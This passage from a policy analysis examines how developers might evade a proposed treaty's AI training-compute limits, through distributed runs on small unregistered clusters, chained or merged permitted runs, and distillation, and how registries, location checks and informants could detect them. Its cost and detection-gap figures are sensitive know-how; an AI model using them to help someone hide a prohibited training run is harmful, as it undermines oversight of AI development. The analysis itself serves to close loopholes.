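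The estimate for 10^25 requires a modest extrapolation. With 34 replicas, Rahman's factor implies that the evader needs 2.7 times as much compute as a central cluster, before any correction for model size. Epoch AI's rough rule gives a factor of 2. At 625 clusters, Rahman's factor is 6.6 and Epoch's is 3.5. Both draw on the study by Charles and colleagues, so they aren't independent. Rahman's estimate is the higher of the two but could still be too low, since Belilovsky and colleagues measured much larger losses with 96 replicas and the standard optimiser, though in a very small model.

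Above 10^26 FLOP, the numbers are little more than guesses. Rahman writes that the precise values at that scale are substantially uncertain. More cautious assumptions about the harm from dividing a model among clusters would lower the estimate of quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 nodes by 49 percent. The Chinchilla law could also make the numbers too high or too low, because its inventors fitted it to runs of no more than 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

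The $3.8 billion price could also be far too high. At 40 percent utilisation, 4,706 clusters would perform about 3.8 × 10^27 raw operations in 740 days, about 15 times the 2.5 × 10^26 that the table's figures imply. The network that matches GPT-5 has the same discrepancy. The chips in both networks would probably spend most of their time waiting for data, because each copy of the model is split across clusters and data must cross the internet at every step. They would be working at less than 3 percent of their peak speed. Pluralis-8B was also split among distant machines, and its chips reached 20.5 percent. The comparison is loose because most of those chips were slower, and slower chips are easier to keep busy. But if an evader could avoid much of the waiting, a run of this size would need far fewer clusters.

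### Data, failures and secrecy

Data could limit an evader more than hardware does. Rahman assumes that the evader never runs out of good text to train on, which he acknowledges is generous. At the upper end, he estimates that training would need "tens of trillions of unique tokens", which is more than anyone has assembled from the open web.

That seems to be a large underestimate. The biggest network performs 2.5 × 10^26 raw operations to train a model with 180 billion parameters. Dividing by six times the parameter count gives about 235 trillion tokens, 16 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. The evader would have to repeat the data many times, and the simulation doesn't account for the diminishing returns from repetition. Rahman expects only a moderate loss of quality, but this much repetition could make it larger. The 34-cluster network needs about 28 trillion tokens, which is more realistic,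 and the two-cluster run needs only 3 trillion.

The simulation also assumes that every cluster finishes its work at the same time, but hardware breaks. Meta reported 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 hours of chip time. At that rate, two small clusters would have about 11 failures in two years, which a couple of technicians could handle. The 4,706-cluster network would have about 36 a day, spread across thousands of secret sites. Existing methods can keep a run going when a site goes offline, so the failures wouldn't necessarily ruin the model, but someone would still have to visit the sites and repair the machines.

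Each visit is a chance for someone to notice the run, and the simulation does not account for getting caught. Rahman recognises that the risk grows with time and would push evaders towards shorter runs. In April 2026, MIRI called it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep such an operation secret, but it was referring to tens of thousands of nodes, and its reasoning doesn't apply to a run with two.

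Other assumptions are unfavorable to the evader. Beyond the tested range, Rahman usually assumes worse performance than the published trend predicts, and he leaves out techniques not yet invented. He originally assumed that developers could compress updates 16-fold, but changed the setting to 150 after Covenant-72B managed 146-fold with little loss. This is a good reason to treat his estimates for the smaller runs as cautious.

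Nobody outside MIRI seems to have tested the simulation, although Rahman released the code and a browser version. Rahman's paper appeared at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. *The Closing Window* cites the paper only for the memory limit, and its author, Peter Barnett, also works at MIRI. Koopmanschap and Barten are independent of MIRI, but their paper is about finding hidden hardware and doesn't check what that hardware could train. Sevilla's review for Epoch AI inspired the simulator, so it can't count as a reply. A month before Rahman's paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* called it unclear how far low-communication training could keep up with the frontier.

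### What the hardware price leaves out

The prices in the table cover chips, servers and the equipment that connects them. Electricity would add little. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, or a kilowatt each. At that rate, two small clusters running for 740 days would use about 570,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $57,000 at ten cents each. Buildings and staff would cost more, especially with thousands of sites, and a ban would probably make unregistered chips more expensive.

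Developers also spend a lot on experiments before the final run. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute, and 12.3 percent and 22.6 percent at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. If an evader needed experiments in the same proportion, compute would cost between four and ten times as much as the final run alone, raising the total from $1.6 million to between $7 million and $17 million. An evader copying a published method would need fewer experiments, and could run them on the same chips if there was time.

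A small company or a rich individual could afford even the higher figure. At 10^25 FLOP, the $31 million for hardware is much less than the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in 2024. Few besides the biggest developers could afford the billions needed for the largest network. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute that year. MIRI describes such costs as "unappealing, but not prohibitive" for anyone with a strong reason to build frontier AI. However, governments already have reason to watch the chip purchases of the few companies that could pay them.

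## Whether many permitted runs can add up to a prohibited model

A developer that keeps every training run under the limit doesn't have to hide any chips. It can use a registered data centre, ask for approval where the rules require it, and try to turn several permitted runs into one stronger model. It could train several models side by side and merge them, or train the same model further in each run. It could also avoid most of the computation by starting from an open-weight model that predates the ban, or by training a new model on the outputs of a larger one.

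### Merging models trained side by side

To merge models, a developer usually copies one model several times, trains each copy (or branch) on different data, and then combines the branches. The simplest way is to average their weights. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* gives the general formula:

θ_merged = θ_0 + λ × [(θ_1 − θ_0) + (θ_2 − θ_0) + … + (θ_K − θ_0)]

Here θ_0 is the starting model, θ_1 to θ_K are the branches, and λ is a number the developer chooses by experiment. If λ is 1/K, the result is a plain average. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses a weighted average in which branches with more training tokens count for more. Merging adds almost nothing to the total computation.

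Averaging can work because branches with the same starting point tend to stay close together, in a region where all the models are good, so a model halfway between two of them is usually good too. Models that began from different random weights may have learned the same things but stored them in different places. Averaging them combines weights with unrelated functions, which usually ruins the result.

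Even related branches interfere with each other when merged, and the interference grows with the number of branches and how long they train separately. *SMAT* (2026) measured this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The separate branches of a small version scored 89.3 on average at their own tasks, but the merged models averaged 70.9 across five ways of merging. A training method designed to make merging easier raised the merged average to 74.5.

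An alternative is to keep the branches separate as experts inside a larger model, called a mixture of experts, where a small component called a router decides which expert handles each token. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) describe how the idea developed in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. Branch-Train-Merge (2022) trained branches on different subjects during pre-training and averaged them. Branch-Train-MiX (2024) turned the branches into experts with a router, then trained the joined model a little more. To keep the experts compatible, FlexOlmo (2025) froze the layers they share.

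Morrison and colleagues extended this to post-training with a method called BAR. They took a finished 7-billion-parameter chat model and trained separate experts in maths, code, tool use and safety. The maths and code experts first had mid-training, which is further pre-training on specialised text. They then averaged the parts of the model that the experts share, kept the rest of each expert intact, and trained only the router. The table compares BAR with other ways of adding the same skills, by average score on 19 tests.

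| Method | Overall | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 |
| Averaged branches, with mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Averaged branches, without mid-training | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 |
| Retraining on everything, without mid-training | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 |
| Retraining on everything, with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 |

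Averaging failed completely after mid-training because the branches' weights had moved too far apart, even though all the branches had a common ancestor. This is a problem for an evader who wants to average large runs, since each branch would train for far longer than these did.

BAR came close to full retraining overall, though it was well behind in code. Joining the experts gave one model several skills, but it was only about as good at each subject as the expert trained on it. In maths, the expert scored 55.8 and the joined model 56.2, while in code the scores were 50.4 and 49.9.

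### Whether joined branches match one large run

*KALAVAI* (Kumaresan, 2026) compared joined branches with a single model trained on all the same data. Kumaresan trained three copies of a partly trained model, one each on code, science and fiction, with no communication between them, and then trained a router to combine their outputs. With 410 million parameters, the best branch had a loss of 2.404 across the three subjects, and averaging the branches' weights gave a worse loss of 2.486. The joined model reached 2.218, very slightly better than the single model's 2.229. The result was almost the same with 1 billion parameters.

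This is only tentative evidence that several small runs can reproduce one big one. The joined model has to run all three branches for every token, so using it takes three times as much compute as using one branch. The router also gave more than 99.9 percent of the weight to a single branch, so the joined model mostly passed each text to the right specialist and used the results of about one run at a time. A single model with 1.4 billion parameters beat the best branch by 10.9 percent, compared with 7.7 percent for the joined model, though training the larger model also takes more compute.

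Kumaresan's runs were also tiny. In the largest test, with 6.9 billion parameters, each branch trained on about 4 million tokens, using roughly 1.7 × 10^17 FLOP. A run just below the MIRI limit would be about five million times larger. The joined model beat the best branch by 6.5 percent, but Kumaresan reported no comparison with a single run at that size. In a separate test of training length, the advantage of joining peaked at 17.7 percent after 5,000 steps and fell to 14.7 percent after 20,000. Freezing some of the early layers reduced the decline.

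Most merging research is on a similarly modest scale. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026), for example, uses models with 4 and 7 billion parameters and 10,000 training examples per branch. Like most merging research, it is meant to combine skills such as coding and following instructions. An evader would need to know whether merging can replace large-scale pre-training, which is a different problem.

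Developers can also combine models without merging weights. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a "mixture of agents", in which models read each other's answers before giving their own. Six open models working this way beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of chat quality. This involved no new training, so a limit on training runs wouldn't have applied. But a better score on a chat test is weak evidence that a group of small models can do what a much larger one can.

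### Continuing the same model in run after run

Developers routinely stop a training run and restart it from saved weights. If they also save the optimiser's state and the position in the data, the new run continues as if training had never stopped. Ten runs of 9 × 10^23 FLOP that each continue from the last are technically one run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, even if the law counts them as ten small ones.

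Splitting training into a sequence of runs could make it less efficient. Developers normally make smaller changes to the weights towards the end of a run, and returning to larger changes for the next one can undo some of the progress. An evader could avoid this by planning the whole sequence in advance. Changing subjects between runs also harms performance, because models forget earlier material. In tests by Morrison and colleagues, a model trained on the new subjects one after another scored 45.3 overall, while one trained on them together scored 47.8. An evader could prevent most of this forgetting by using a similar mix of data in every run.

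Developers can also add parameters to a trained model and continue training it, a technique known as model expansion. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that this saves between 20 and 76 percent of training compute. They recommend that regulators account for the saving when they count a model's training compute.

The MIRI draft probably makes a sequence of ten large runs illegal, but not clearly. If the second run counts as post-training, it is nine times the 10^23 FLOP limit. If the developer argues that all ten runs are still pre-training, an inspector can reply that they form a single run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. However, the treaty's notes describe the lower limit as a rule for models that already existed when the treaty took effect, which a developer could use to argue that neither limit covers its sequence.

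Much smaller runs are harder to deal with, because runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s can perform that many operations in about a week. A hundred such runs, each continuing from the last, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about two years. The cluster would need no registration, and the developer could claim that no run had needed permission. Others could argue that the hundred runs were really one, so the treaty should state in advance whether runs that continue from one another count as a single run.

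### Ten runs of 9 × 10^23 FLOP

Suppose a developer gets approval for ten runs of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, each just below the MIRI limit. Together they use 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is nine times the limit, 2.7 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3, and a little less than half the estimated compute of GPT-4. A registered data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish all ten in under a month at 40 percent utilisation.

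If each run continues training the model from the previous run, the developer can train one model sized for the full 9 × 10^24 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would have about 270 billion parameters and train on 5.5 trillion tokens, or 550 billion in each of the ten runs. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 10 percent on the curve that Charles and colleagues measured. The final model should be nearly as good as one trained in a single illegal run with the same total compute.

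If the runs are parallel branches, each can train a model with about 87 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens. The branches must start from the same model, which the developer could download. The benefit the developer gets from its compute then depends on how it combines the branches.

| | Ten runs in sequence | Ten branches, averaged | Ten branches, joined with a router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the final model | 270 billion parameters | 87 billion | Up to 870 billion |
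| Likely quality | Close to one run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP | Possibly worse than a single branch | About as good in each subject as the branch that studied it |
| Best evidence | Ordinary training, which developers regularly stop and resume | Failure after mid-training at 7 billion parameters | Success at up to 7 billion parameters, mostly with short training |

The joined model is the most uncertain of the three. If Kumaresan's result held at this scale, the model's average loss would match that of a single run nine times over the limit. But it could still work only as ten separate permitted specialists, with a router that is good at choosing among them. The difference would probably show up in problems that require several kinds of knowledge at once, such as designing an experiment and writing the software to run it, because a router that chooses one specialist at a time can't combine what they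 know.

No public experiment seems to have trained branches of this size separately for more than a trillion tokens and then compared the merged model with one trained in a single long run. Researchers would also need to test whether the merged model does as well on hard tasks as its average loss would predict. Until they have done both, merging is only a possible way around a ban. Successive runs are a more serious problem because they require no new technique.

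There is no sharp line between distributing a single run and merging separately trained branches. DiLoCo merges its replicas hundreds of times in what everyone would call a single run. A developer that merged ten branches and started ten more from the result would be doing the same thing with longer gaps between merges. If the law counts each branch as a separate run, it has to limit how often branches can exchange weights.

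### Starting from open weights

Training Llama 3.1-405B, which anyone can already download, took 38 times the compute that the draft would allow for a new run. The question is how much a developer could improve such a model with the training that remains legal.

Permitted post-training may not improve a model's general ability very much. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant improvement, of about 2 percent, once it uses 14.4 percent as much compute as the original training. For Llama 3.1-405B, that would be about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 50 times the draft's post-training limit.

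Narrow skills need much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of Minerva, a Google model that improved at maths after fine-tuning with less than a tenth of the compute used in its original training. BAR more than doubled its starting model's maths score and quadrupled its code score, but that model had learned from older maths and code data, so it had much room to improve. QwQ-32B, which had less room, gained only a point or two in Prime Intellect's run.

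These figures describe current methods. Scher and colleagues worry that inventions that make much better use of fine-tuning could suddenly leave the existing limit too high. They consider such a breakthrough more dangerous to the treaty than steady progress, which would give some warning.

The post-training limit also applies to each run separately, so many permitted runs can again add up to more than the limit. Fifty-five post-training runs of 10^23 FLOP would together reach the 14.4 percent mark for Llama 3.1-405B. A developer could also train ten experts from the same open model, each in a different subject and within the post-training limit, and then merge them. The merged model would have all the original model's general ability plus ten new specialities. This seems the most practical use of merging under the draft, since the expensive pre-training is already done and BAR has shown that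 the method works on a small model.

California's vetoed SB 1047 also treated fine-tuning separately. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues report in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that the final bill covered a fine-tuned version of a large model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. That compute level was almost a third of the bill's main threshold. The MIRI draft is stricter in relative terms, because its post-training limit is one tenth of its limit for new models.

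### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The teacher's text can be cleaner and more useful than ordinary web pages. If the developer can see the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word, the student learns from those too. They contain much more information than the single word a human author chose.

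Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar forms of reuse can reduce training compute by up to about tenfold. One run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP might then produce a model as good as one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the total for all ten runs in the example. They caution that such estimates come from experiments not designed to measure this reduction, so the factor of ten is best treated as a rough upper figure.

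Generating a token takes the teacher about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on a token. Llama 3.1-405B would therefore need about 8 × 10^23 operations to generate a trillion tokens, almost as many as a training run at the MIRI limit. This wouldn't count as training under the draft, because generating text doesn't change the model's weights.

Distillation depends on having a good teacher. Under a ban, the available teachers would be models that already existed, and a student usually ends up slightly worse than its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos think reuse can sometimes produce a model better than the original, but a developer couldn't get past the frontier just by repeating distillation. The main danger is that existing abilities spread into models that are cheaper to run. A student could also be a better starting point for further training than anything else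 its developer could build within the limit.

Harned describes how a company might avoid the EU's rules by training a teacher model with more than 10^25 FLOP, never offering it in Europe, and selling a student model there that was distilled from it with less compute. He adds that this might fail because the EU can also classify a model by its abilities. An international ban would handle this case more simply, since the teacher's training run would be illegal wherever it took place. The ban would still need a rule for teachers that are already legal.

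### Counting a model's ancestors

The obvious legal answer is to count all the compute behind a model, not just its last run. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes including all the compute the developer used upstream of the final system, including to train any teacher model. It criticises the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for recommending a method that leaves the teacher out. Under that method, a developer could report only the final step, which uses little compute.

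Aguirre goes further and would count every computation that could have changed the model's output, however far back it happened. Fine-tuning adds to the original model's total, and a distilled model inherits its teacher's total. He doesn't mention merging, but his definition covers it, since each branch affects the result. Discarded models don't count, and the tally stops wherever a person has significantly changed the material passed from one model to the next.

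The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines on the AI Act that a developer deciding whether a model passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This includes the compute behind any weights that the developer merged or used as a starting point, and the compute used to generate private training data, even samples that the developer discarded. For a model below the threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly changed the weights.

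The Commission's treatment of distillation is less clear. The guidelines mention the compute used to generate the training data, but that passage doesn't specify whether to add the compute used to train the teacher model, though the general rule suggests it should be added. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the guidelines as attributing the original model's compute to smaller versions distilled from it. Developers also have a large exception: they don't have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data.

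| | Continued training | Merging | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Separate limit for post-training, but no rule for adding runs together | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Aguirre | Added to the original model's total | Covered by the definition, though not named | Teacher's training counted |
| European Commission | Counted, including any weights used as a starting point | Training of all the merged weights counted | Generation of private data counted, but not of public data |

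California's SB 53 also adds some runs together. Its compute threshold includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes. The definition doesn't mention merging or distillation. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. The state later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law.

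These rules trigger paperwork and safety duties, so gaps in them matter less than gaps in a ban would. Pistillo and colleagues argue that regulators should use a compute threshold as a filter to decide where to look more closely. The filter can be rough because someone examines the model afterwards. A ban needs a more precise boundary because a developer has to know before starting a run whether it is a crime.

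It is also hard to assign responsibility when several developers work on the same model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. This spares thousands of people who make small adjustments. But under a ban, a group could pass a model along, with each member training it a little more, so the limit would have to apply to the model's total training compute, whoever did the work.

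### Why a strict count would ban too much

Counting the compute used to train a model's predecessors, as Aguirre does, would be hard to combine with a low limit. His cap of 10^27 FLOP leaves room for a model built on large predecessors. At 10^24 FLOP, any fine-tuning of a model like Llama 3.1-405B would be illegal, even a small run by a hobbyist. The MIRI draft avoids this by giving post-training its own limit and not counting the compute used to train the original model.

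Web text also causes a problem, because much of what people now publish online comes from AI models. A developer that trains on recent web pages is therefore learning from those models, even if unintentionally. If a single page written by GPT-4 added GPT-4's training compute to the total, the new model would start at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and be illegal before its own training began. Aguirre's exception for human changes helps only where somebody has rewritten the text. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. This is realistic, but it would let a developer publish a teacher model's outputs and then train on them without counting the compute that went into them.

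A more workable rule for the MIRI draft would start counting training compute when the treaty takes effect. All later training of a model and its ancestors would go into one total, with a limit of 10^24 FLOP for new models and 10^23 FLOP for anything built on a model that predates the treaty. If branches share an ancestor, its training would count once. This rule would stop developers from using successive runs, repeated post-training or merged branches to exceed the limits, while leaving people free to make small changes to existing models. Distillation would need a separate provision, perhaps a limit on how much text from a large model a developer may deliberately use for training.

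The treaty's technical body could propose such a rule without a new treaty, because the draft lets it suggest changes to technical definitions. The United States or China could veto the change. In urgent cases, the head of the body could immediately lower the compute limits for up to 30 days.

### Whether an inspector could prove a model's ancestry

A cumulative rule works only if inspectors can find out what a model was built from. Under the draft, this is fairly easy for runs above 10^22 FLOP, because inspectors see the training code, which shows the starting weights, and can ask for copies of the model saved during training. They could require every developer to name the starting weights and check them against a hash, a short digital fingerprint of a file. Kumaresan already uses hashes to make sure all his contributors start from the same model. Inspectors could also repeat a short part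 of the training to see whether it produces the declared weights.

The first of the ten runs in the example would also attract attention, because it would train a model of 270 billion parameters on only two tokens per parameter, a tenth of the usual amount. That makes little sense unless the developer plans to continue training. Inspectors could ask why, and the draft lets either the American or the Chinese inspector refuse approval. A smaller model would look less suspicious, but the developer would need more data to use the same compute.

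A finished model that comes without records is harder to judge. A hash can't link it to an earlier model once someone has trained it further, because changing even one weight changes the hash. Comparing the weights is more helpful. Models with a common ancestor often remain similar enough to average, so an inspector who can average two models successfully has good reason to suspect that they are related. Failing to average them doesn't rule out a common ancestor, since the branches in the BAR experiment had one and still couldn't be averaged after mid-training.

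Some joined models would be easier to trace. BAR keeps part of the original model unchanged as one of its experts, so an inspector with both sets of weights could compare them. A distilled model shares no weights with its teacher. It may write like the teacher, but it could have picked up the same habits from the web, so an inspector would need the training data or a witness to prove the connection. It is also uncertain how well any test of ancestry would work against a developer trying to defeat it.

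Even a perfect test of a model's descent couldn't show how many operations went into training it. An inspector might prove that a model descends from Llama 3.1-405B and still not know whether its owner added 10^22 FLOP or 10^24. Testing the model's abilities would help, since a model that does far better than others with the same declared compute deserves an investigation. But better data or a better algorithm could also explain the difference, so a high score alone wouldn't prove a violation.

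Inspectors have the least evidence about runs below 10^22 FLOP, because nobody has to keep records of them. Governments could put the burden of proof on developers by requiring a documented history for any model above a certain size or ability. A developer that had chained together a hundred small runs would then have to explain where its model came from. This requirement would be effective against a company that wants to sell its model openly, but not against someone who keeps the model secret or releases it anonymously.

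## Whether hidden small clusters can be found

A developer who spreads a single run over many small clusters has to keep inspectors from finding them, or at least from learning what they are for, while one who chains permitted runs together can do all the training on declared chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten give inspectors three jobs: watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as clusters shrink.

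The other two jobs deal with chips that somebody already knows about. In a monitored data centre, inspectors can install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work. New chips are easy to follow because TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Smaller clusters make both jobs more expensive because more people can break the rules, but inspectors can watch a chip in a small cluster as they would in a large one. To find a hidden cluster, they need physical traces, paperwork or an employee who reveals it, and a small cluster has fewer employees and leaves fewer traces and less paperwork.

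### What a small site looks like from outside

AI chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so a large site needs cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. Ten thousand H100s could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but they would need the kind of cooling equipment usually found on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. The table shows how this clue disappears as sites shrink, using figures from Koopmanschap and Barten.

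| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where similar equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43 percent of American commercial buildings |

Satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts. In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above that size and missed all four below it.

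Electricity records have the same weakness. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 100 kilowatts, but millions of ordinary American businesses use about that much. The largest cluster that could stay unregistered under the MIRI draft would draw about 16 kilowatts, a sixth of what the smallest site in the table draws, so it is unlikely to be found from the air or from an electricity bill.

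These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They also warn that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single public study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the whole system depends on finding hidden sites, because otherwise inspectors see only the computing power that owners choose to show them. But they don't want researchers to work only on detection, since progress on the other two jobs may be easier.

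Rahman doesn't rely on physical signs for clusters this small either. He rates several other measures by how well they would work against private groups and against governments.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against governments |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes per cluster | Medium | Medium |
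| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

The ratings are Rahman's own judgements, not test results. He recommends using the first four measures together. He gives each measure a single rating regardless of the size of the run, but a measure that would expose a network of thousands of clusters may do little against a network of two.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. It traced far more chips, 15.7 million, to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China and nearly 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for,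 which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

It isn't a very reassuring limit for a ban that worries about clusters of 16. A million chips would fill 62,500 of them.

A chip registry is meant to close this gap by requiring owners to report every chip they hold, transfer or scrap. MIRI expects that once governments have located most existing chips, an evader will have little chance to keep any hidden.

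The smaller the training run, the more complete the registry has to be. The two clusters that could reach the MIRI limit in two years need 32 chips, or one in every 630,000 AI chips in the world. A registry that missed only 0.1 percent of chips would leave about 20,000 unregistered, enough for more than 1,200 clusters of that size. That would be too few for the largest network in Rahman's simulation, which needs about 75,000 chips, but far more than the 544 needed for his 34-cluster network. These estimates are rough because they treat all AI chips as equally fast, but a registry clearly works much better against large networks than small ones. Rahman's rating of "high" seems right for a run of 10^26 FLOP but too generous for one of 10^24.

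### Checking where a chip is

A registry is only as good as its owners' reports, so Rahman would add a way for chips to confirm their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no further away than

d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Asking from several servers narrows the area, but MIRI says the method gives only a chip's general location. That is good enough to show that a chip has left the continent where its owner registered it. It probably wouldn't show that 16 chips had moved from a declared data centre to an office across town.

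Rahman goes further, writing that location checks on enough chips would "preclude distributed training". Officials could visit the reported locations, and many chips ceasing to report at once would itself be a warning. This argument is convincing for a network of thousands of sites, but a few dozen missing chips would attract less attention because some chips break or go out of use every day.

Location checks also have to be hard to fake. MIRI cautions that current chips' security wasn't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from making a chip report a false location. Many existing chips can't be upgraded to support location checks, so Rahman expects the gap to last until the chips now in use wear out or become obsolete. He has the same reservation about offline licensing, under which a chip stops working unless its owner regularly renews a licence.

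### The American bill on chip locations

The United States may soon require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have some way of showing where they are. The Chip Security Act, which would impose this requirement, is meant to stop smuggling to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, though The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) noted that the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it.

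In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the final defence bill. The act was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Chip companies have disagreed about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Eastland reports that Nvidia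 has since announced it will require some foreign cloud companies to install software that can track its chips for American government audits.

The act may not require location signals, however. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House committee passed in March, which would let the Commerce Department accept periodic audits instead and give it a year to impose any requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. The department could also keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it, but wouldn't have to. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, wants that record to be compulsory because it could later help inspectors verify a treaty.

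The final version may differ in its details, but the act is an export law, so an American company that kept its chips in the United States wouldn't have to show anyone where they were. An international ban would need a much wider registry. The act would still be useful preparation, since it would make manufacturers build and test some of the technology.

### Why memory matters

The MIRI draft measures a cluster by its speed, but chips of similar speed can have very different amounts of memory. Rahman found that a cluster just below the speed threshold could have more than three times as much memory as 16 H100s. The extra memory lets each site hold a larger model.

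Rahman's limit of 1,280 gigabytes would remove that advantage. (He gives the limit as 4,000 gigabytes at one point, but this seems to be a slip, because his proposed definition uses 1,280.) The largest model an unregistered site could hold would fall from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion, which helps explain why he expects an evader to need about five times as many sites.

The cost would rise much less, because each site would hold fewer chips. Rahman estimates an increase of about 50 percent for a run of 10^25 FLOP. In April, a month before his paper, MIRI had said the change "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. Rahman's figure is lower and more specific, but the two may refer to runs of different sizes.

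The amendment would affect only the four mid-sized networks in Rahman's list of the cheapest. The smallest network and the two largest already use clusters with exactly 1,280 gigabytes, so their owners wouldn't need to change anything. If his estimates apply to the 34-cluster network, it would grow to about 170 sites and cost about $46 million instead of $31 million. An evader who could afford $31 million could probably afford $46 million, but running 170 sites without anyone finding out would be harder.

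### Informants

Rahman proposes rewarding people who buy, install or repair an evader's chips if they report the operation. He bases this on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. Such a programme needs no new technology, so it could begin as soon as a ban did.

The risk to an evader grows quickly with the number of people involved. Suppose each of n people independently has a probability p of reporting the run before it ends. The chance that nobody does is

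(1 − p)^n

The table applies this to three of Rahman's networks, assuming two people per site and a 1 percent chance that each person reports the run. Nobody knows the real probability, so the last column is only an illustration. The failure figures use the rate Meta reported while training Llama 3.1-405B.

| Sites | Chips | Hardware failures in 740 days | Chance that nobody reports the run |
|---|---|---|---|
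| 2 | 32 | 11 | 96% |
| 34 | 544 | About 190 | 50% |
| 4,706 | About 75,000 | About 27,000 | Practically zero |

On these assumptions, Rahman's memory limit, by spreading the 34-cluster run over 170 sites, would reduce an evader's chance of keeping it secret from about 50 percent to about 3 percent. The limit would not make the two-site run easier to detect. That run would stay secret about two times in three, even if each person had a 10 percent chance of reporting it.

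The calculation probably exaggerates the danger to large networks. One technician can look after several sites, and an electrician who connects a rack of computers may not know what they are for. The people involved aren't independent either, since an evader would choose loyal staff. But a large reward might tempt someone who would otherwise keep quiet.

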